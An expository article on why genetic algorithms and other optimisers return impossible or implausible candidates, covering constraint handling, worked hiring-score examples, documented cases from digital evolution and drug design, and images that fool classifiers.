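# Genetic algorithms that produce impossible combinations of features

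## What a genetic algorithm does and what makes a candidate impossible

A genetic algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of trial solutions, breeds new ones from the better of them and discards the worse. The user supplies a way to write any solution as a list of values and a rule that scores each list, and the algorithm looks for the list with the highest score. John Holland laid the theoretical groundwork in the 1970s, and people have since used the method for tasks ranging from scheduling hospital staff to finding new catalysts. In *A Genetic Algorithm for Navigating Synthesizable Molecular Spaces*, Lo, Coley and Matusik (2025) consider it still competitive with newer machine-learning methods for designing molecules.

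The algorithm combines values freely. Unless the set-up excludes impossible combinations, the highest-scoring list of values may describe a person, a molecule or a machine that cannot exist.

An invented hiring score shows the problem at its smallest. It describes a person by three whole numbers: age *a* (18 to 70), years of schooling *s* (0 to 22) and years of work *w* (0 to 50). Each year of schooling earns three points, each year of work earns two, and each year of age costs one:

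f(a, s, w) = 3s + 2w − a

A 45-year-old with 12 years of schooling and 20 of work scores 36 + 40 − 45 = 31.

### The algorithm step by step

A candidate assigns a value to every feature. The user first chooses an encoding, the form in which the program stores a candidate. Many genetic algorithms use a string of 0s and 1s, but for the hiring score a list such as (45, 12, 20) is enough. The program then generates an initial population, typically hundreds or thousands of random candidates, and computes the fitness score of each, here f.

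The next step is selection, in which the program draws parents from the population at random, with odds that favour high scores. It still picks weak candidates sometimes, which keeps some variety in the population. Crossover combines two parents into a child. For example, cutting (45, 12, 20) and (52, 18, 25) after the first value can produce the child (52, 12, 20), which has the second parent's age and the first parent's schooling and work. Mutation then makes a small random change, such as turning the 20 into a 23. The children replace some of the old population, completing one generation. Many versions also keep the best few candidates unchanged so that the top score doesn't fall.

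```
P = N random candidates
score every candidate in P with f
repeat:
    draw pairs of parents from P, favouring high scores
    crossover: build a child from each pair
    mutation: randomly change a few of the children's values
    score every child with f
    P = the N best of P and the children
until the best score stops rising or the budget runs out
return the best candidate in P
```

Nothing in these lines depends on what the values mean, which is much of the method's appeal. Aickelin (1999), in *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Optimisation Problems*, a thesis on nurse rosters and shopping-mall layouts, repeats the common argument that a user needs to change only the encoding and the fitness function to move from one problem to another. The same property allows impossible combinations, because a program that never uses the meaning of "age" does nothing to keep age consistent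 with other features.

### The problem in symbols

Write Dᵢ for the domain of feature *i*, the set of values it may take. The search space S is the product of the domains,

S = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ,

which contains every combination the encoding allows. For the hiring score that makes 53 × 23 × 51 = 62,169 combinations. The loop above maximises f(x) over all of S. But only some subset F of S can exist, so the problem the user wants to solve is

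maximise f(x) subject to x ∈ F ⊂ S.

A constraint is a stated rule that helps to mark out F. Pošík (2022), in *Constraint Handling in Evolutionary Algorithms*, a set of lecture notes, uses the two standard forms, an inequality g(x) ≤ 0 and an equality h(x) = 0. Suppose that schooling starts at six and that nobody studies and works in the same year. Then a person's age must be at least s + w + 6, which gives the inequality

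g(a, s, w) = s + w + 6 − a ≤ 0.

Of the 62,169 combinations, 33,737 (about 54 per cent) obey this rule, but every combination that scores above 80 breaks it. The highest-scoring point in S is an 18-year-old with 22 years of schooling and 50 of work, at 148 points. The highest-scoring point that obeys the rule is a 70-year-old with 22 years of schooling and 42 of work, at 80. The 18-year-old breaks the rule by 60 years. The amount by which a candidate breaks a constraint is called its violation, which is zero for a candidate that obeys the constraint.

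Equality constraints are harder to satisfy than inequalities. When the features are continuous, almost no combination in S satisfies h(x) = 0 exactly, so practitioners usually require |h(x)| ≤ ε instead, where ε is a small tolerance.

Many real rules are conditional. For example, *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) notes that a person without a job must have zero weekly working hours. If employment is coded as *e* = 0 or 1, the inequality hours ≤ 168e expresses this rule, since a week has 168 hours. More generally, "if A then B" means "not A, or B". The constraint language for tabular data in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) can therefore express conditional rules using only arithmetic comparisons joined by "and" and "or".

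The constraints are somebody's description of F, and they can wrongly exclude candidates that could exist or admit ones that couldn't. A woman who held a job all through university may break the hiring rule even though she exists. Without that rule, the 18-year-old with fifty years of work satisfies every remaining constraint. A candidate is infeasible if it breaks a stated constraint, and impossible if it cannot exist, whether or not anyone wrote the rule down. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, suggests that rules go missing because experts hold much of their knowledge implicitly, and because some solutions seem so ridiculous that the experts never think to exclude them.

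### Ways a candidate can fail

Some candidates are logically impossible. A record may combine a postcode from one city with the name of another, although the postcode determines the city. Encodings can cause the same problem. Programs often store a colour as three yes-or-no features (red, green, blue), exactly one of which should be 1. A search that treats the three as independent can return an object that is both entirely red and entirely blue. *GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) uses both examples. Someone who knows what the columns mean can usually write the missing rule quickly.

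Arithmetic failures are harder to see, because each value can look ordinary. In the loan data that Simonetto and colleagues studied, the monthly instalment I follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332. A row with those terms and an instalment of 200 describes an impossible loan, even though 200 is a common instalment. Simonetto and colleagues identified ten such relationships between features in this dataset, seven of them non-linear, and 94 bounds on single values. Checking one column at a time catches only violations of the bounds.

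A candidate is physically impossible when its features describe something that cannot exist in the real world. For example, two atoms cannot sit at the same point in space, but a file of coordinates can still place them there. An energy model that nobody tested on such an arrangement may even give it an excellent score, as happened in one of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected.

A molecule can also obey every law of physics and still be one that nobody can make. Lo and colleagues define the makeable molecules as those a chemist could reach by repeatedly applying known reactions to purchasable ingredients. Their version of this set uses 196,907 ingredients and 91 reaction rules. Unlike the other kinds of impossibility, this one depends on which reactions are known and which ingredients are on sale, so a new reaction or a longer catalogue enlarges the set. The set is also an approximation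 because, as they acknowledge, a route on paper does not guarantee a successful synthesis.

A candidate is implausible if it breaks no known rule but resembles nothing in the real population. For example, a 56-year-old with no schooling and fifty years of work satisfies the hiring constraint exactly, by having started work at six and never stopped. Such people have existed, but an employer's files probably contain none. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses a similar definition, under which a plausible candidate has feature values that lie within the data distribution and are not outliers. Plausibility is a matter of degree, and it depends on whose data are taken to represent the population. An implausible candidate may describe a rare but real person, so it should be treated with suspicion rather than rejected like an impossible one.

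### Possible, but not from here

All the failures so far depend only on the candidate. Reachability depends on where the search began, and it matters only when the candidate is supposed to be a changed version of something that already exists. The usual case is a counterfactual explanation. For example, when a bank's model rejects an applicant, the explanation is an altered copy of the applicant's data that the model would accept. The applicant can act on it only if they can change their circumstances to match the copy.

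Kothari and colleagues define the reachable set of a person x as every point x + a, where a is a change the person can make. Their toy example has two yes-or-no features, whether a loan applicant has applied before and whether the applicant is 60 or older. Each can change from no to yes but not back. All four combinations describe real people, and someone who starts with no to both can reach all of them, while someone with yes to both can only stay there. In the toy data, the most accurate model rejects exactly the people with yes to both, so 42 applicants can make no change that would get them the loan.

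A candidate can be impossible even when every feature changes in an allowed direction. Suppose a 40-year-old applicant has 12 years of schooling and 10 years of work, and the search proposes (41, 16, 10). No value has decreased, and the candidate easily satisfies the hiring rule, but the applicant would have to complete four years of schooling in one year.

A candidate can resemble real data and still be impossible for a particular individual to reach. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) notes that closeness to the data shows only that a candidate could be some observed person, not whether this individual could become like that person. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) gives the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a visa to attend a conference in the United States. A similar student who was born elsewhere and gets the visa is entirely plausible, but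 the refused student cannot change birthplace. The survey also describes the converse, in which a person takes a series of available steps and ends up with an implausible combination of features. The model has seen few such cases, so its prediction deserves little confidence.

Papers are hard to compare because they use "feasibility" and "plausibility" inconsistently. Schleich and Zhang treat "age can only increase" as a feasibility rule and use plausibility to mean that the features make sense in the real world. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) instead treats limits on the new values as feasibility and the rule about age as plausibility.

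### Where knowledge of F can enter

The loop has two sources of information about the problem: the encoding, which fixes S, and the fitness function, which returns a number for each point of S that the program tries. Neither contains F unless someone adds it. Pošík therefore classes evolutionary algorithms, the family that includes genetic algorithms, as unconstrained search techniques, and Aickelin considers the lack of a pre-defined way to include constraints probably one of their biggest drawbacks. Eiben and Smith (2015), in their textbook chapter *Constraint Handling*, attribute the difficulty to crossover and mutation, which typically ignore constraints, so two parents that satisfy a rule may have a child that does not.

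Impossible candidates don't always cause a visible error. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, distinguish known constraints, which are in the problem statement, from hidden ones, which are not. Users typically discover a hidden constraint when a simulation crashes, but Le Digabel and Wild warn that a violation may also go unnoticed. A scoring formula never crashes, so it doesn't provide even that warning. It gives the 18-year-old with fifty years of work a score of 148, and the program treats that score like any other.

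Knowledge of F can enter at four places.

The first is the encoding. If the program has no way to write down an impossible candidate, it cannot return one. In Aickelin's example, four binary digits can represent only the whole numbers from 0 to 15, so a variable with those limits needs no further rule. But a variable with an upper limit of 20 needs five digits, which also allow the values from 21 to 31, so the encoding alone no longer rules out every impossible value.

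The second place is the operators, crossover and mutation, which the user redesigns so that they turn possible candidates into other possible candidates. Lo and colleagues use this approach to keep their search among molecules that can be made. Someone has to design these operators for each kind of problem.

Third, the program can subtract a penalty from a candidate's score that grows with the violation, so that impossible candidates still arise but lose their advantage. This works best when the size of the violation can be measured. Le Digabel and Wild call a constraint quantifiable if one can measure how far a candidate satisfies or breaks it. If the program can only tell whether a candidate breaks the constraint, the penalty is the same for a slight violation as for a severe one.

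The last place to deal with impossible candidates is a later check on finished ones, which either discards or repairs them. This is appealing because it leaves the algorithm unchanged. But the check can be slow, and Lo and colleagues note that software that looks for a way to synthesise a given molecule may take minutes for each one. Discarding impossible candidates also cannot supply valid ones that the search never produced. Kothari and colleagues show that a method that generates many changes and then filters them can miss a valid one unless the first step generates every possible change. In the hiring example, if the search had settled on candidates scoring above 80, the filter would have to discard all of them.

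## How crossover, mutation and selection produce impossible combinations

A smaller version of the hiring score has few enough combinations to check one by one. Age A is 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60, years of schooling E are 10, 13, 16 or 20, and years of work W are 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Each year of schooling now earns two points, each year of work earns one, and each year of age costs one:

f(A, E, W) = 2E + W − A

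The rule is the same as before. A real person needs 6 + E + W ≤ A.

Of the 100 combinations, 50 obey the rule. The best score among these is 10, shared by (30, 20, 0), (40, 20, 10), (50, 20, 20) and (60, 20, 30). The highest score among all 100 is 60, for an impossible 20-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 40 of work. Of the 50 combinations that break the rule, 46 score higher than every combination that obeys it, and the other four tie with the best of those.

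A little algebra explains why the split is so clean. Let r = A − 6 − E − W be a person's spare years, the time since the age of six spent neither at school nor at work. An impossible candidate has a negative r. Substituting r into the score gives

f = E − 6 − r.

At any given level of schooling, then, each spare year lost adds a point to the score, and this continues at the same rate when r falls below zero. A possible person has r ≥ 0 and so can score at most E − 6, which is never more than 14 (the ten-year steps in age and work lower the actual maximum to 10). This limit doesn't apply to impossible candidates, so the 20-year-old, with r = −46, scores 14 + 46 = 60.

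### Crossover

Suppose both parents have possible combinations of features. One is 60, left school after 13 years and has worked for 40 years. The other is 30, has 20 years of schooling and has never worked. Crossover cuts both lists after the first value and swaps the ages.

| | Age | Schooling | Work | Spare years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 60 | 13 | 40 | 1 | 6 |
| Parent | 30 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
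| Child | 30 | 13 | 40 | −29 | 36 |
| Child | 60 | 20 | 0 | 34 | −20 |

The 30-year-old child would have to be at least 59 to have done all that. Its sibling is possible, but scores worse than either parent. Each pair, parents and children, has a total of 5 spare years and a combined score of 16. Crossover has only redistributed the same years and points, and the child with too few years has received more of the points. Selection then favours that child over both parents and is likely to drop the sibling.

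Suppose the population contains each of the 50 possible people once, and the program picks parents at random and makes the same cut. Then 16 per cent of the children are impossible, and 13.6 per cent of all the children outscore every possible person. If the program keeps the best tenth of the children, it keeps only impossible ones after one generation.

Rules that fix an exact total are even easier to break. *Aproximación práctica a los métodos de selección de portafolios de inversión* (2024), a Spanish-language text on choosing investment portfolios, gives the example of ten employees in four departments, written as four digits, one per department. Cutting 1243 and 2134 in the middle and swapping their second halves gives 1234 and 2143, which both still add up to ten. Doing the same with 2242 and 3232 gives 2232 and 3242, which add up to nine and eleven. The first pair works only because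 the first two digits add up to three in both parents.

This is awkward for the building block hypothesis, the usual explanation of why crossover helps. It holds that crossover joins good parts of different candidates into good wholes. Aickelin shows how a constraint undermines it, using strings of five binary digits scored by their number of 1s. The fragment 101 at the front and the fragment 11 at the back combine into 10111, a high-scoring string. If a rule forbids more than two adjacent 1s, each fragment is still good by itself, but together they break the rule, whereas 110 and 11 would not. This kind of interaction is called epistasis, meaning that the value of one gene (one entry in the list) depends on the others. Aickelin blames it for the failure of a standard genetic algorithm on the nurse rosters, where the worth of one nurse's shift pattern depends on who else is working.

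A classical result from population genetics describes where crossover leads if nothing else intervenes. As *Geiringer Theorems* (2013) sets it out, repeated crossover without selection drives an infinitely large population towards a state in which the frequency of any combination is the product of the frequencies of its separate values:

P(A, E, W) → P(A) · P(E) · P(W)

In that state, the features no longer depend on one another, so a candidate's age carries no information about its years of work. Common values stay common. If the starting population is again the 50 possible people in equal numbers, about 17 per cent of the final mixture is impossible. Crossover alone therefore leaves most of this population possible, and only selection turns the impossible minority into the winners.

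A genetic algorithm can produce impossible combinations even when it only uses values that real people have. *PermuteAttack* (2020) uses a genetic algorithm to explain credit-scoring models. It swaps the features of two parent applicants at random, and its mutations replace a value with one that occurs somewhere in the training data. Each value in a child can therefore be ordinary even though no applicant could have the combination. The method keeps candidates near the original applicant by limiting how many features may change and by how much, but it loosens those limits when it finds no answer.

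### Mutation

Mutation usually changes one value without changing the values that depend on it. The 60-year-old parent has only one spare year and eleven possible single-value mutations.

| Mutation of (60, 13, 40) | New scores (old score 6) | Can the person exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Age to 50, 40, 30 or 20 | 16, 26, 36, 46 | No |
| Schooling to 16 or 20 | 12, 20 | No |
| Schooling to 10 | 0 | Yes |
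| Work to 30, 20, 10 or 0 | −4, −14, −24, −34 | Yes |

All six mutations that raise the score produce an impossible person, and all five that produce a possible one lower it.

Some moves between possible combinations require two changes at once. Getting from (50, 20, 20) to (60, 20, 30), which both score 10, means adding ten years to both age and work. Changing age first lowers the score to 0, while changing work first raises it to 20 but produces a 50-year-old who would need to be 56. A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will therefore change work first, and will not then correct the age because that would lower the score by 10.

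A rule that links two features can also make a combination unlikely rather than impossible. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) gives the example of reaching a higher level of education after only six months.

Software configuration has many strict rules that link features. *We're Not Gonna Break It! Consistency-Preserving Operators for Efficient Product Line Configuration* (Horcas, Strüber and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a mobile media program with 22 on-or-off features. Three of these are screen sizes, and exactly one of the three must be on. Ordinary mutation flips one randomly chosen feature. Switching off the current screen size leaves the program with none, and switching on another leaves it with two, so no single flip can change the screen size validly. Horcas and colleagues find that standard genetic operators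 tend to create invalid configurations, which other tools then have to fix during the search. *A Lattice-based Method for Optimization in Continuous Spaces with Genetic Algorithms* (2024) concludes that crossover and mutation must treat linked genes jointly.

### How small the possible share can be

In the example, half of the search space is possible, which is generous. Hellwig and Beyer (2018), in *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization*, define the feasible share as

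ρ = |F| / |S|,

the size of the feasible set divided by the size of the search space. One can estimate it by drawing many random candidates and counting those that satisfy the constraints.

A single equation can make ρ very small. *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms* (Venkatraman and Yen, 2005) describes two variables measured to two decimal places, which have 10,000 combinations, and one equality constraint that leaves only 50 of them, or 0.5 per cent. The rule about ten employees allows more, since 282 of the 10,000 four-digit strings add up to ten. A single inequality excludes fewer combinations than an equation, but the effects of several inequalities multiply. Twenty independent rules that each allow half of all combinations together allow about one in a million.

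Real systems can have far more than twenty. *"Sampling" as a Baseline Optimizer for Search-based Software Engineering* (2016) includes a model of the options in the Linux operating system, with 6,888 features and 343,944 constraints. Of 10,000 random settings, fewer than four were valid. At that rate, a random starting population of 300 would probably contain no valid settings, so selection would have none to favour.

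The standard test problems for constrained search have similarly small shares. Hellwig and Beyer count 112 problems in the set that a 2017 competition used, and the feasible share exceeds 0.1 per cent in only 12 of them. *Helper and Equivalent Objectives* (2019) lists the shares for an older set of 24 problems, which range from 99.9971 per cent down to several that round to 0.0000. Benchmark designers want hard problems, so these figures show how small the share can get but are weak evidence of what is typical.

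A search may also generate impossible candidates at a different rate from their share of the space. In the hiring example, half the space is impossible, but possible parents had impossible children only 16 per cent of the time because children inherit some of their parents' structure. The rate can be much higher in other searches. *The importance of being constrained* (2022) cites experiments on differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Highly competitive versions of it generated up to 93 per cent infeasible points on the more complicated test functions. Those points broke even the simple constraint that variables stay within their permitted range.

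### Selection needs a score that pushes against the rule

A search space can contain many impossible candidates without harm if they score badly. If the signs in the example are reversed, so that the score is A − 2E − W, and everything else stays the same, crossover and mutation still produce the same impossible people, but each of them scores −10 or less. The winner, with a score of 40, is a 60-year-old with ten years of schooling and no work, who could exist. Impossible candidates win under the original score because the changes that lead them to break the rule also raise their score.

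Unfortunately, some impossible candidates usually score higher than the best possible one. Venkatraman and Yen give the example of a production line whose owner wants the highest profit. If materials, labour and machines were unlimited, profit would be too. Constraints of this sort stop the score from rising, so the best possible candidate tends to sit right at the limit, with better-scoring impossible ones just beyond it.

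### Scores learned from real cases

So far the score has been a formula that somebody chose, but often it is a surrogate model, fitted to past data to predict a result that is slow or expensive to measure. For example, the employer might fit a model to the performance of past employees. All past employees were possible people, so the data include no 20-year-olds with forty years of work. The model still returns a number for them by extending the pattern fitted to real people.

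Two models can agree on everyone who exists and still disagree completely about everyone else. Compare the original score with a second one that differs only in the bars around r:

f = E − 6 − r

g = E − 6 − |r|

A possible person has r ≥ 0, so f and g are equal for all 50 possible people. If f predicts their performance perfectly, so does g. But f gives 60 and g gives −32 for the 20-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 40 of work. A search that maximises f returns that 20-year-old, while a search that maximises g returns one of the four best possible people. Testing the models on more employees would never reveal this difference.

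No fact could settle which model is right about the 20-year-old, because no such employee will ever have a performance to measure. In engineering, by contrast, it may be possible to build an oddly shaped wing, and if it flies badly, a prediction that it would fly well is wrong. *Fast Genetic Algorithm for feature selection* (2024) uses the term "false optimum" for a point that is best according to an approximate model but not according to the real function. It warns that even a model with a small error can have its best point arbitrarily far from the real one.

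The search also makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose a model scores unfamiliar candidates too low as often as too high. The candidates it underrates disappear, while the ones it overrates survive and breed. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) reports that the optimiser moves towards wing designs that are rare or absent in the training data, because prediction errors there make them look better than they are. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this "objective hacking" in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of methods that search using only past data. Good average accuracy does not rule this out. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a nearly perfect fit can still lead to choosing the worst candidate of all.

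Extrapolation isn't necessary for impossible winners, though. A hand-written formula produces them as well, as the hiring score does.

### What other optimisers share, and what they don't

Any method that maximises f well enough over the 100 combinations will return the same 20-year-old. A program that listed all 100 scores and took the highest would do so without crossover, mutation or a population.

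Gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves a candidate a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest, also produces impossible combinations, but more gradually. If the features may take values between the listed ones, each step on the hiring score can subtract one year from age and add two years of schooling and one of work, which uses up four spare years. A 40-year-old with 13 years of schooling and 10 of work has eleven spare years, so the third step produces an impossible combination, a 37-year-old with 19 years of schooling and 13 of work.

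*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) found the same problem in practice with a gradient-based method that varied each feature independently. On income data, nearly 80 per cent of its counterfactuals changed the person's education. More than a third of those were infeasible, mostly because the person gained a higher degree without getting older. In one counterfactual, a 22-year-old with a high-school education finished professional school, married and worked longer hours, but was still 22.

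Replacing the genetic algorithm with another strong optimiser therefore does not solve the main problem. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) treats gradient ascent, evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimisation (which uses a model's uncertainty to choose the next candidate) as alternative ways to search a learned model, and warns that such a search can lead to regions where the model is unreliable.

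Recombination is specific to genetic algorithms and their relatives. It can combine two possible people into an impossible one in a single step, using only values the parents already had. The 30-year-old offspring in the first table is 29 years too young for its other features, and a search that moved in small steps would have passed through many less extreme candidates before reaching it.

Even this depends on how the program recombines the parents. Arithmetic crossover takes a weighted average of their values instead of swapping them. The average of (60, 13, 40) and (30, 20, 0) is (45, 16.5, 20), a possible person with 2.5 spare years. *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) gives the general condition: averaging is safe if the possible region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two possible points stays inside it. The hiring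 rule gives a convex region when the features can take any value in their ranges, but either-or features do not. Averaging an entirely red object with an entirely blue one gives 0.5 for each colour, which breaks the rule that exactly one colour must be a 1. Mutation can still move an averaged child outside the possible region, and the child gains points under the original score when this happens.

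## What searches without constraints have produced

The 20-year-old with forty years of work comes from an invented score, but real searches have produced lenses, molecules and programs with the same fault. Lehman and colleagues collected many of the best-known cases. They asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32 stories as a "greatest hits" selection. The stories come from the people who ran the experiments, so they are good evidence that such things happen. They can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody counted the searches that went as planned.

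### Lenses, atoms and rocks

Christian Gagné and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design a system of lenses. A different kind of optimiser had earlier produced two families of designs that looked likely to be the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Such a lens breaks no law of physics but is impossible in practice, and the specifications evidently set no limit on thickness.

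William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cage of the buckyball. The genetic algorithm gave higher fitness scores to arrangements with lower energy, which it calculated using a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at a single point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists changed the model to prevent atoms from occupying the same point, and the team ran the search again. The new result also had a very low energy, but it broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

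The second run is more worrying because, after the patch removed one kind of impossible candidate, selection favoured another kind that the model scored too highly. Nothing in the account suggests that a second patch would have been enough.

In Marc Schoenauer's case, a team used a search to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each candidate layout with a standard geophysics criterion based on how the waves align. The search returned layouts with very high scores, which delighted the team, but an expert saw chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could accept as a solution. Quite different structures can produce similar echoes, so a good match does not single out the real one. Geologists rule out most of the alternatives from experience, which the score did not take into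 account.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier, using a simulator to calculate the forces. The problem looked hard, yet nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These high scores led Feldt to look for a fault. He found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Some solutions braked with so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and the solution received a perfect score.

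Simulated creatures have also gained impossible abilities. Karl Sims evolved bodies made of jointed blocks to swim in a simulator that calculated motion in small time steps. The method worked well for ordinary movement, but its errors built up when a body part moved very fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors pushed them through the water by adding energy that had no physical source.

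Other surprises in the collection have a different cause. When Sims scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. The score measured speed but didn't require walking. No rule about which bodies can exist would have helped, because a tall body that falls over is possible. Sims instead let each creature settle before he began measuring its speed.

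### How often the best-scoring molecules can be made

In *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, Gao and Coley (2020) checked how many of the top-scoring molecules from computer searches a chemist could make. They used ASKCOS, a program that plans a synthesis by working backwards from the target molecule to ingredients that can be bought.

They first ran the program on existing collections. It found a route for 89.8 per cent of the molecules they sampled from MOSES, a set of small molecules chosen as starting points for drugs, and for 68.3 per cent of those from ChEMBL, a large database of biologically active compounds. It found one for only 3.5 per cent of those from GDB17, a computer-generated set made by exhaustive enumeration. Some of the ChEMBL molecules without a route are natural products that chemists have extracted from living things, so the lack of a route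 means only that a molecule is probably hard to make. The useful comparison is between one set of molecules and another.

Gao and Coley then tested three search methods: two genetic algorithms and a neural network that writes molecules as strings of text. The scores combined several desired properties into one number between 0 and 1. When the searches started from ChEMBL, the program found routes for only 30.2 per cent of the top 100 molecules on the hard tasks, and for 60.1 per cent on the tasks that Gao and Coley class as trivial. On several tasks, particularly with the genetic algorithms, it found routes for few or none of the top 100, so discarding the molecules without routes at the end would have left a chemist with few or no candidates.

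Searching for a high score appears to cause much of this. Gao and Coley also tested neural networks that imitated a database of molecules without trying to maximise a score. The molecules these networks produced had synthesis routes about as often as those in the database. The comparison isn't exact, since these networks did not include a genetic algorithm, but the result fits the earlier account of selection.

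As a remedy, Gao and Coley multiplied the score by a quick estimate of how easy a molecule is to make. On the hard tasks, an estimate called SA_Score raised the share of molecules with a synthesis route from 30.2 to 80.2 per cent, while another, SCScore, raised it only to 55.4 per cent. The gap makes sense because SA_Score agreed much better with the planning program. It scored 0.87 at separating molecules with a route from those without, against 0.61 for SCScore, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

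Including the estimate in the search lowered the best molecule's score, by more than 0.2 on some tasks. That is a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1, but Gao and Coley point out that a score is worthless if nobody can make the molecule. It is fairer to compare the best makeable molecules found with and without the estimate, and in some cases including it raised that score. They suggest first running the search without the estimate and discarding the molecules that have no synthesis route. If the remaining molecules score worse than the discarded ones, they suggest repeating the search with the estimate.

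Optimising a score can also produce molecules that are useless for reasons other than being hard to synthesise. Docking software estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, and chemists use it because it is far cheaper than testing each molecule in a laboratory. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, Guo and Schwaller (2024) maximised only the docking score for a protein called ClpP. Their generator, Saturn, is a language model trained by trial and error, not a genetic algorithm. After 10,000 evaluations, its best molecules were heavy and greasy, with long stretches of carbon. Such molecules tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly, and Guo and Schwaller call them "not meaningful".

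They also reproduce earlier results for GraphGA, a genetic algorithm, on the same task. After 400,000 evaluations, a second planning program could not find a synthesis route for any of GraphGA's top 100 molecules. For a method that builds molecules only from known reactions, it found routes for 65 of the top 100. But that method's molecules scored only 0.23 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of drug-likeness, below GraphGA's 0.32. Restricting the search to known reactions helped with synthesis, but the docking score still favoured greasy molecules.

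When Guo and Schwaller included drug-likeness, SA_Score and the planning program in the score alongside docking, one version of Saturn reached a drug-likeness of 0.70, and 91 per cent of its strongly binding molecules had a route. But it found only about four distinct ones in each run of 1,000 evaluations, compared with 49 when the score contained only docking and the planning program.

### Images that only a classifier recognises

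An image classifier is a kind of surrogate model. It learns from labelled pictures and then gives any new picture a confidence for each label, for example "99 per cent a lion". In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used that confidence as the fitness score of an evolutionary search, hoping to produce recognisable pictures.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" (2015) describes a genetic search for images that a classifier would label as handwritten digits with high confidence. The classifier had been trained on 60,000 examples, and the search could change each pixel independently. In fewer than 50 generations, every run had produced images for each of the ten digits that the classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. To a person, they looked like static. A second version of the search used a small evolving network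 to generate the whole image, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Its images were more regular but no more legible.

A classifier for 1,000 kinds of object, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool when the search altered images pixel by pixel. The median confidence reached only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 kinds had images classified with more than 99 per cent confidence. With the pattern-painting encoding, the median rose to 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations. Many of these images contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Some repeated the fragment many times, and removing the extra copies usually lowered the confidence a little.

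These images are possible, unlike the 20-year-old, since any grid of pixel values is an image. But they are extremely implausible, because no handwriting or photograph looks like them. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that such a classifier learns only to tell the classes apart. It divides the whole space of images among its labels, and the part it assigns to "lion" can be far larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy. A search can move deep into the area where there are no such photographs. The same gap appears in the two hiring models, which agree on every real employee but disagree about the impossible 20-year-old.

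Better classifiers have not closed it. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on the original type of object classifier, AlexNet, and on two later designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They also tried a much simpler search that keeps a single candidate. It starts from a black image, changes one random pixel at a time and keeps the change if the confidence rises. With 50,000 evaluations for each kind of object, the median confidences were:

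| Classifier | Painted patterns | Independent pixels | One pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.2% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.8% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

ResNet-50 was the hardest of the three classifiers to fool with the two evolutionary searches. ViT-B/16, the most recent, was the easiest to fool with independent pixels, and fooling it took far fewer evaluations. The one-pixel search succeeded on all three while changing less than 4 per cent of the canvas, so its final images were almost entirely black. This search has no population or crossover, so its success also supports the earlier point about other optimisers.

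One way to try to make a classifier harder to fool is to add the fooling images to its training data under their own label. Nguyen and colleagues did this for 15 rounds with the digit classifier, and each new version was as easy to fool as the last. Retraining the object classifier, however, cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. When Gupta and colleagues retrained AlexNet, its confidence in the painted patterns fell only from 90.8 to 84.0 per cent. Retraining did protect ResNet-50 against independent pixels, where confidence fell from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent, but the one-pixel search still reached 99.7 per cent on the same classifier with three times the evaluations. The details of the retraining may matter, since Nguyen and colleagues saw a benefit only when they used about seven times as many fooling images as photographs of any one object.

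### Programs that pass the test without doing the task

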